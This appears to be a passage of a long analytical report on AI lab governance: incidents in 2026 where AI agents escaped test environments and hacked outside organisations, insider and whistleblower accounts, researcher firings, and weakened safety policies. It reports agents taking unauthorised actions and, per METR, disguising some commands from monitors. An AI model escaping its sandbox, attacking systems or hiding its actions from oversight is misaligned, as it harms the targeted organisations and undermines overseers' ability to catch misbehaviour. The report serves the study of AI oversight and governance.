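| Anthropic, from April | Wrong settings in the test environment | Nobody found the breaches until Anthropic searched its records in July | Robinson blames the industry's fast, improvised way of working but gives no evidence about this decision |
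| Google and Meta | Models escaped from test environments | The companies didn't notice the attacks as they happened | None in the Times article |

The last column contains little evidence for any company except OpenAI, and some of the OpenAI evidence comes from anonymous employees. The technical faults are much better documented than the reasons for the decisions, because companies are more willing to publish a list of software flaws than a manager's email. As a result, technical explanations may look stronger than they are.

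### What failures at several companies can prove

The escapes should be concentrated at one company if its culture caused them, whereas a cause that developers share should produce failures at several companies.

Some evidence points to OpenAI in particular. Its models were involved in more known incidents than any other company's, including about a dozen in which they hacked or tried to breach organisations or took other unauthorised actions. Daniel Kokotajlo told the Times that "in some sense, this is an OpenAI-specific problem", and blamed very bad security and sloppy training. But he added that the other companies were not much better. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

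Invented numbers can illustrate how much this spread should change someone's mind. Suppose each of the other three developers would have a 30 percent chance of a serious escape in a year of heavy testing if OpenAI's own culture were the main cause, and an 80 percent chance if the cause were something all the developers shared. If their failures are otherwise independent, the chance that all three have an escape is about 3 percent in the first case and 51 percent in the second, so escapes at all three would favour a shared cause by about 19 to 1.

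The same evidence doesn't help distinguish the shared causes from each other. Someone would give each developer an 80 percent chance whether they blamed competition, Silicon Valley's habits, or the difficulty of training a model not to cheat.

The developers' failures may not be independent either. Dubach reports that OpenAI has said other incidents, involving the UK's AI Security Institute and the security firm Irregular, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Both organisations test models from more than one developer. If a single mistake by a shared tester caused all three escapes in the example, the relevant chances would be 30 and 80 percent, and the evidence would favour a shared cause by less than 3 to 1. The fault would then lie partly in how developers choose and supervise their contractors.

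The government institute might be a useful comparison because it sells no models and has no launch dates. If an agent escaped from a test the institute designed, commercial pressure on the tester can't have been the reason. Knowing whether this was the case would require the details of the incident.

Incident counts are also misleading without the number of tests. If one developer reports 12 escapes in 10 million tests and another reports 3 in 1 million, the second has a quarter as many escapes but two and a half times the escape rate. OpenAI's large total could reflect worse security, more testing or a more thorough search after July.

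Developers can count only the incidents they find, and they have some choice over which ones they publish. Any comparison made in June would have missed Anthropic's breaches. Agents may also interfere with the evidence. METR found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had disguised some of the commands they ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its monitors ultimately see. METR's collection of incidents is helpful because a developer's press office didn't choose them, although METR still depends on developers for much of its access.

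A whole industry can also share a culture. Tom's Hardware quotes Robinson criticizing "OpenAI and other labs". His theory predicts failures at more than one company, so the failures at four companies refute only the narrower claim that OpenAI is uniquely careless.

Models escaped at Google and Meta as well as at OpenAI, which makes start-up culture a less likely explanation for the incidents. A Hacktron researcher told the Times that OpenAI still seemed to follow the security practices of a start-up, but Google and Meta are large, long-established companies with big security departments. If their models' escapes resembled OpenAI's, inexperience can't be the whole explanation, and the cause is more likely to be something newer that the four companies share, such as the way they train and test agents or the race to do it first.

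METR has proposed that developers log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the findings. According to The Decoder, the proposal's central questions are what "motives" lay behind a model's misbehaviour and how training produced them. The answers would help show whether developers share a technical problem. To separate culture from competition, investigators would also have to ask about people's motives. At OpenAI, they would need to know what the on-call staff believed on 27 June, whether anyone had told them about the internet access in May, and how keeping the tests off for another month after 5 July would have affected the schedule.

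## How much insiders' accounts prove

OpenAI has not explained why its staff let the hacking test continue on 27 June 2026. But since 2024, many people who have worked at frontier developers have publicly described how their managers treat such warnings. Most say their employer put something else ahead of safety. They differ widely in how much they saw, how precisely they describe it and what they risked by talking.

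### The accusations of 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people could keep control of AI systems far more capable than they are. His remark about safety culture became famous when he resigned in May 2024, but he also made a more concrete complaint. OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent of its computing power, and Leike said it was "struggling for compute", according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI closed the team that week and said it was integrating the group more deeply across its research. Leike later joined Anthropic, as Fortune (2024) noted. His job there gives him an interest in OpenAI looking careless, though he made his complaint before he moved.

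Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had left a month earlier. In August he told Fortune that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence at OpenAI, about 16 remained. He didn't think those who left had coordinated, and described "people sort of individually giving up".

Kokotajlo's own departure helps explain why so few of them spoke. Many OpenAI employees received much of their pay as a form of equity. Under the paperwork they signed on joining, anyone who left had to sign a general release, which waives legal claims, within 60 days. Otherwise OpenAI would cancel their equity, including the vested part, which they had already earned. The exit papers also included a promise not to disparage the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up equity that reportedly made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

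Vox revealed the terms in May 2024, and OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). In June, 11 current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risk.

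The letter gave few details. Kokotajlo, one of its organisers, told The New York Times that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build artificial general intelligence first. The only specific complaint Platformer found from him in that article was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The confidentiality agreements may well explain the vagueness, but readers still can't know what any withheld evidence would have shown.

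OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" for staff, as Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported.

Two months before the letter, OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it wasn't clear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner later gave his version in an interview, which thezvi summarises in *OpenAI #8*. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident he sent the memo to the board, and human resources gave him a formal warning for it. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him the memo was why he was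 being dismissed rather than warned again. The official reason was that he had shared a document with three outside researchers. He describes the document as harmless brainstorming.

### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma led the safeguards research team at Anthropic until 9 February 2026. In his resignation letter, he warned that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had seen, in himself and in the organisation, how "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* (2026) noted that he offered no specifics.

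Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic a few days after it released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* reported suggestions from industry observers that a push to ship fast had compromised his team's safety protocols. The passages of his resignation letter that news outlets quoted don't say this. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's AI safety lead Mrinank Sharma resigns*, Sharma wrote that he had achieved what he wanted at Anthropic, including defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism that the company had put into use. He hoped to study poetry next. Eastern Eye's *AI safety chief Mrinank Sharma quits Anthropic to study poetry* reported that Anthropic had made no official comment a day later, but that Ethan Perez, a safety leader there, called Sharma's work critical to the safety of Anthropic and other labs.

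Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, was more direct. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

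Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. He told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

He also explained the two companies differently, describing a problem of belief at OpenAI and competitive pressure at Anthropic. In the thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation. At Anthropic, he thought, people understood the danger but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. Few people can compare the two from the inside, although four months is a short time to judge a company.

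### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was trying to get rival developers to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Current models write out many of their intermediate steps, which gives people a chance to spot misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve that chance. Wang had signed a petition for slower AI development.

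Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reconstruction by Wall Street Journal reporters, describes how the dismissals happened. On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of them had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company whom METR had hired to help with its investigation. A week later OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and fired them.

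The researchers replied on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied being The Information's source. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their claim that they dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite". They said Korbak believed he was following company policy when he talked to METR, during an investigation so unusual that OpenAI was still working out its procedures. By their account, Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and Wang opened a sensitive email to an executive by mistake and told the executive.

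They also wrote that the firings had left their former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure what the rules allowed. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety experts. They wanted written rules for working with outside organisations, so that everyone would know what was allowed.

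OpenAI's research leaders answered the next day in a statement that Financial Express prints in full. They said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had also uncovered a breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They said the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that OpenAI encouraged critical debate, forgave good-faith mistakes and had never fired anybody for raising concerns. They added that the company was about to sign contracts with outside assessors and agreed that keeping models monitorable needed an industry-wide commitment. The leaders wrote that they had championed the three researchers' voices and were "deeply sad" about the outcome. They preferred to keep employment matters private and didn't expect a public exchange to resolve anything.

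OpenAI seems to have given each researcher a different reason. Korbak said it told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing (*OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, The Indian Express, 2026). Turner, Scorah and Koch quote Balesni as saying he heard that he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said OpenAI cited her access to the executive's inbox. It had given her that access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it nearly a year earlier. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. She added that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, the messaging app, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

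The researchers' own history helps OpenAI's case. While he still worked there, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reproduces the post. The open letter also says that staff could disagree openly until the week of the dismissals. OpenAI had even put Korbak, a known critic, on the team that dealt with METR. The company also had an ordinary reason to worry about leaked designs, since even Anthropic, which has promised METR "employee-like access", excludes its model architectures because they might leak.

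OpenAI, for its part, has not publicly identified the policy, document or message that justified the firings, though a clear policy would be easy to quote. It should also have records that could confirm or refute important parts of the researchers' story, such as Wang's requests to the IT department and the permission Balesni says he had to talk to Greenblatt. The researchers' account has a gap too, because nobody can now read the messages that disappeared. Korbak calls the disappearing-message setting basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. thezvi suggests that OpenAI may be vague now because being frank in Aschenbrenner's case made it look worse.

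A clumsy hunt for a leaker would explain the known facts about as well as retaliation would. Balesni himself wrote that part of him hoped it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The motive may matter less to the people still at OpenAI, because an employee who can't tell which conversation with an auditor got Korbak fired has good reason to avoid all of them. Korbak said colleagues had told him they were afraid, though this is second-hand.

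*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. OpenAI still gave four outside organisations some access in November, although the researchers had feared it would use the firings as an excuse to abandon outside evaluation altogether. That access will be less useful if the staff who meet the evaluators are afraid to talk.

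### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who resign in protest aren't typical of the staff. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, 95 percent of employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. Transformer counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had left by the following May. Four of them, including Leike, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner, appeared not to have signed, compared with about 5 percent of all employees. Those four had apparently disagreed with most of their colleagues about OpenAI's leadership months before they left. That doesn't make them wrong, but their views aren't a representative sample of what the staff thought.

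The 95 percent weren't neutral either. Platformer pointed out that their equity stood to be worth millions of dollars if OpenAI carried on as a commercial company under Altman. People who stay at a frontier developer usually keep a stake in its success, and confidentiality agreements limit what they can say about the company.

Judging a company by counting its critics is nearly impossible, because outsiders can't see how many worried employees stay silent. Imagine a developer with 3,000 employees, three of whom resign and publicly accuse it of neglecting safety. Perhaps 60 employees are seriously worried and one in 20 speaks up, or perhaps 900 are worried but speaking up is so risky that only one in 300 does. Outsiders see three critics in either case. If the company then fires somebody in a way that frightens the rest, the number of critics may fall while the number of worried employees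 rises.

Some employees who stayed have also voiced concerns. The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but added, in the post that Stanciuc quotes, that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His admission that there is no plan is better evidence than his estimate of the risk. Sceptics often suspect AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products sound powerful, but a company gains nothing when its own head of alignment science says it has no plan. The admission also suggests technical difficulty rather than bad habits, since he describes people who are trying and don't yet know how to succeed.

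Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who had signed the petition for slower development made up 8 to 10 percent of all frontier lab employees. If she was right, the worry extends well beyond the few who resign. But the signatories selected themselves too, and someone can want the whole industry to slow down without thinking their own employer is careless. An anonymous survey of all staff would be more informative, if employees trusted it.

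### What makes an account worth believing

The table compares the accounts by what each person was in a position to know and what anybody else can check.

| Person and role | What they could have seen | Most specific claim | Documents or corroboration | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, joint head of Superalignment, OpenAI | The computing power his team received | The team was short of computing power | OpenAI's earlier promise of 20 percent | It closed the team and spread the work across its research |
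| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, OpenAI | His own exit papers | Leavers had to promise not to criticise OpenAI or lose equity they had earned | The paperwork, and Vox's reporting | It said it was removing some of the terms |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, Superalignment researcher, OpenAI | His own memo, warning and dismissal | OpenAI fired him partly for sending the board a memo about weak security | His own account | It accused him of leaking |
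| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research, Anthropic | How Anthropic handled its safeguards | Staff constantly face pressure to set aside what matters most | None in his letter | No official comment at first; a colleague praised his work |
| Jacob Coxon, model-training researcher, OpenAI and Anthropic | Colleagues' attitudes at both companies | Both are racing, and many at OpenAI haven't absorbed the stakes | Hubinger agreed about the danger | Anthropic had recently promised to put safety before speed when they conflict |
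| Tomek Korbak, safety researcher, OpenAI | METR's investigation and his own dismissal | OpenAI fired him over how he talked to METR, which was his job | OpenAI had put him on the team working with METR | He broke clear policies, and the firing wasn't about safety concerns |
| Mikita Balesni, safety researcher, OpenAI | The internal debate about models that hide their reasoning | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt | Greenblatt denies leaking; OpenAI should have a record of the permission | The same |
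| Jasmine Wang, safety researcher, OpenAI | Her own access to the executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove the access, and reported her mistake | OpenAI should have her requests | The same, and the access itself wasn't the problem |

The most useful accounts are specific enough that evidence could disprove them. Leike's complaint about computing power would be false if his team had received its 20 percent. Sharma said that people at Anthropic face pressure to set aside what matters most, but nothing the company could publish would refute this, because nearly everyone with a job could say the same about their workplace.

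An insider's specific claim is stronger evidence when others can check it against a record. The best records are ones the insider didn't write, such as a contract or a server log.

An account's credibility also depends on what the speaker stood to gain or lose. Kokotajlo gave up a fortune to keep his right to criticise OpenAI, which is good evidence that he believed what he said, though sincere people can be mistaken. A single remark can also go against the speaker's interest. Coxon wanted people to think Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly, so his admission that he hadn't seen it compromise safety is more credible than most of his accusations.

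Matching accounts from several insiders are stronger evidence than one account only if the insiders reached them independently. Similarly, escapes at several developers prove less if one shared contractor caused them all. Coxon told the Journal that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shaken him, so his alarm about that attack adds little evidence beyond the report.

By these standards, Kokotajlo's account of the exit agreements is strong. He described definite terms in a document that other departing employees also had, he lost money by refusing them, Vox reported them independently, and OpenAI changed them. His account establishes that OpenAI had used pay employees had already earned to discourage them from criticising the company. His charge of reckless racing, made at about the same time, is much weaker because it depends on his judgement of other people's motives.

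Sharma's letter is weak evidence that Anthropic neglected safety. He probably knew more about the company's safeguards than anyone else in the table, but he named no specific decision or ignored warning, praised some of the company's work, and found the same failing in himself. He may have seen something serious and kept it confidential, or he may equally have wanted a different life.

OpenAI's statement about the three researchers does badly on the same tests. It is vague and serves the company's interests, and the company holds the records that could support it. The duty to protect former employees' privacy excuses some of that, though the three had already described much of the dispute in public.

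### From priorities to causes

Even a true account of a company's priorities may not explain why a particular safeguard failed. If OpenAI left Leike's team short of computing power in 2024, it gave long-term safety research a lower priority than it had promised. But more computing power for that research would not have fixed the software service through which OpenAI's agents escaped in 2026.

Most of these witnesses also weren't at the companies when the incidents happened. Leike and Aschenbrenner left OpenAI two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Sharma left Anthropic about two months before its models began breaking into other organisations in April. Coxon was at Anthropic for most of the summer, but he trained models and didn't claim to know how the company had set up its security tests.

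Aschenbrenner's account most resembles the later events because it concerns security. He says OpenAI punished him for a warning in 2024, and two anonymous employees told The New York Times that executives had dismissed their warnings before the 2026 break-in. If both accounts are true, OpenAI's leaders had been treating security warnings as a nuisance for at least two years, which looks more like a habit than a response to one launch date. But Aschenbrenner was worried about foreign spies and the two employees about how tests were monitored, so they were asking for different precautions.

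To prove that a company's priorities caused a failure, a witness has to show that somebody asked for a particular safeguard, that the company refused it for a known reason, and that the safeguard would have prevented the failure. The two anonymous employees supply the first two parts, and they make the strongest case of any insiders that commercial pressure was a cause of the break-in. OpenAI's estimate that its present monitoring would have given more than a day's warning partly supports the third. But staff had already let the test continue after the alert of 27 June, and they might have done the same after another alert.

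Korbak probably knows more about the attack than any other former employee who has spoken under their own name. He has publicly discussed METR's access, the monitoring of models and his own dismissal, but not who approved the restart on 7 July or why.

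## Whether boards and safety policies hold when they are costly

Nobody outside OpenAI knows who approved the restart of 7 July, or whether a board or committee could have prevented it. Frontier developers set up such bodies and write safety policies so that important decisions don't depend on whoever is on duty. The best evidence about whether this works comes from occasions when obeying the board or the policy would have meant losing money, staff or the company's lead, because compliance shows little when the company has nothing to lose by it.

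### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and its board kept control when the company later opened a for-profit subsidiary, according to Silicon UK. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to investors. They could dismiss the chief executive without asking Microsoft, which had invested billions.

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them, as Rob Wiblin recounted on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all the staff threatened to quit. The directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

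The dispute may not have been mainly about safety. A law firm that the new board hired concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the dismissal, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. The directors also told the staff almost nothing, and the dismissal might have lasted if they had published their reasons. Even so, the episode shows that a legal power to remove the chief executive is of little use if the staff and the main investor side with him.

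In October 2025, OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests against a stated public purpose. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, slightly less than Microsoft. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the power to challenge the change, and they obtained conditions in return for letting it through:

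- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.

These powers over safety are stronger than those of most companies' boards, but the people using them were not very independent of the company. At the start, every Foundation director except the committee's chairman, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, so directors who wanted to overrule the company would mostly have been overruling a board they sat on. The power to halt releases also wouldn't have stopped the test in July. There is no public record of the committee ordering a halt that managers opposed.

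### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

Companies also rely on specialist teams to look for danger and argue for delay. OpenAI has broken up at least three of these teams since 2024 and disputes a report that it broke up a fourth.

| Team | Its job | When it ended | What OpenAI said or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Working out how to control AI far more capable than people | May 2024 | Said it was integrating the work more deeply across its research |
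| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and society were ready for very capable AI | October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left | Moved the staff to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining OpenAI's mission to staff and the public | February 2026 | Called it routine reorganisation |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks and designing ways to contain them | July 2026, according to the Financial Times | Denies disbanding it |

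The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is partly about wording. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, first reported the Financial Times' account as fact, then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that she should have asked for comment. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks within existing teams. OpenAI says these staff all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Constantin originally objected that no single team considers all the risks together any more. Jain's role only partly answers that objection, because one manager can't do the work of a team.

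Jain's predecessor left the same summer. In July, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (ETV Bharat, 2026) identifies Jain's predecessor as Johannes Heidecke and lists two other recent departures, the ethics chief and Joshua Achiam. Achiam had led Mission Alignment until OpenAI dissolved it and made him "chief futurist", a job he held for about six months.

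OpenAI's reasons have some merit. A biosecurity expert who works alongside the people training a model may notice a problem early enough to fix it, while a separate team may only get to comment on a finished product. But if the expert's boss is also responsible for the launch date, the boss will often be the one who settles conflicts between safety and the schedule. Still, OpenAI's central team didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the team's reported breakup.

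Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google, by contrast, is moving a 90-person AI responsibility team out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into global affairs. Critics fear the team will lose access and independence. People therefore object both when safety staff move closer to the engineers and when they move further away. Their place in the organisation chart matters less than whether they can see an unreleased model and stop work on it, which none of these announcements settled.

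### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was the best-known attempt to decide such things in advance. It set levels of dangerous ability and required matching safeguards for each. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training or hold back the model until they were. Even at that time, the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had already reached the same level without them.

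Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. Anthropic now expects to delay development only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant and it has a significant lead over its competitors. In place of the pledge, it promises to publish safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Anthropic argues that stopping while others continue could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were moving so fast.

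Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine that methods of assessing and reducing risk weren't keeping up with the models. He worried that without clear trigger points, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of Anthropic's retreats, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also complained that Anthropic had written a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, one with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally.

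Anthropic's reasoning for the new condition may be correct for each company separately, but if every company adopts the condition, none may ever have to pause. Suppose three developers each promise to pause if their models become too dangerous, but only when they are six months ahead. If they stay within four months of each other, the promise never applies, however dangerous the models become. The old pledge might also have failed under competitive pressure, but Anthropic would have had to break a public promise, which people would have noticed.

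Anthropic has still slowed down since dropping the pledge, most recently with its six-week postponement in November, but managers now decide case by case. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic tells investors that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless AI does much of its AI research.

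### Who could overrule Anthropic's founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to protect the company's mission from commercial pressure. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. By July 2026 they were global health leader Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Anthropic planned to add a fifth trustee.

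The trust shares control with three other groups. The table combines details from NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Group | What it can decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The trust | Elects and removes most of the board | Can't dismiss the chief executive directly, and generally has no vote on other shareholder matters |
| The seven co-founders | Cast 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | Lose this power once most of them have left |
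| Other employees | Vote on a few special matters | Have no say through these shares on ordinary ones |
| Public investors | Cast the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters | Can't outvote the founders |

Trustees who wanted to stop a dangerous project could replace directors until a majority of the board agreed with them, and that majority could then dismiss chief executive Dario Amodei. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the trustees might well lose if both groups stayed loyal to Amodei, as OpenAI's staff did to Altman.

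The trust has appointed directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, who joined the board in 2025 and is now the lead independent director. There is no public record of it removing a director or blocking a decision on safety grounds. It had an obvious chance to object when Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, because earlier versions of the policy required the board to consult the trust before approving changes. The trustees may have found Anthropic's argument convincing, or objected without effect.

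thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body, not an AI safety body. The board does have a safety and risk committee, but The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. People with their experience can ask whether a company has followed its own process. They would need outside help to judge whether a sandbox is secure. Anthropic has also used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

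### Objections from inside OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Late in 2026, Wiblin argued that pressure from staff, journalists and informed critics had achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He wrote that many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and that managers fear losing talent if staff decide they are working for the bad guys. He thought scandals at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that autumn showed how much this pressure was needed.

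He pointed to OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang, and said the reasons they were given were "really weak" and probably a pretext. According to Hindustan Times, the three had raised concerns about new model designs inside the company before they were fired. They addressed their open letter to the board and OpenAI's safety committees.

The public answer came from OpenAI's research leaders. A finding from an independent committee would have been more convincing, even if it upheld the dismissals and revealed no confidential details. The committees may have looked into the case privately, but staff deciding whether to speak up would have no way of knowing.

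Google DeepMind's limits on military work were a different kind of promise, but they also loosened when they became expensive. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* recounts how they changed. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders secured a term keeping their technology out of military and intelligence work. In 2018, DeepMind pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Google's AI principles ruled out weapons and some surveillance. In February 2025, chief executive Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement of new principles that left out those bans. He later told an interviewer that nothing about the principles had changed.

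The Pentagon pressed AI companies in 2026 to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee the work, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied. Google signed a deal a few weeks later, and Turner learned of it from a Signal group.

*Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) cites a BBC account of the terms, which bar the government from using the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control". The restriction therefore depends on who decides what is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who also resigned, told the BBC that Google's governance wasn't adequate for classified work. Google replied that it reviews public contracts through a consistent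 process and lets staff raise ethical concerns without retaliation.

Google can reasonably say that a company may change its position on national defence, and many people think AI firms should help their country's armed forces. Turner's complaint about process is harder to answer, because the company had a channel for objections but gave him no decision. Staff also have limited freedom to raise such objections outside the company. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported in November that DeepMind researchers wanted release from their confidentiality agreements.

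Rohin Shah, who leads safety research at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that he wasn't enthusiastic about companies making firm safety commitments under public pressure. He thinks company safety teams probably do the most to make AI systems safe in practice. A good team can respond to a problem that no policy covers, but its influence depends on managers who are free to ignore it.

### Scoring the documents

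*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety frameworks of 12 developers with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and recorded the passages that justified each score. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so the newness of the field doesn't fully explain the low scores.

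The gap was widest in governance, where the median score was 20 percent and the best existing commitments combined would score 75 percent. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing, and often left it unclear who would make the final decision. Several frameworks measured risk relative to competitors, which the researchers warned could let standards fall across the industry.

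The governance score included risk culture. The researchers looked for written commitments on matters such as the tone leaders set and whether staff can speak up. On one of these items, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10 percent or less. A low score means a company had written little about the item, so a company with excellent habits could also score low if it hadn't written them down.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that companies may not follow their documented commitments, and that they checked only whether a commitment existed, not how good it was. A score also can't show how long a company will keep to its framework. Anthropic's framework got the highest score in December 2025, and two months later the company rewrote it and removed the pledge to pause.

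The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades AI companies on their safety frameworks and on other practices, such as how they treat whistleblowers and what safety research they publish. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got a D or D-minus. No company got better than a D on planning for AI that people might lose control of. The institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, and its graders relied heavily on what companies had published or chosen to tell them. The grades came before the break-ins of 2026.

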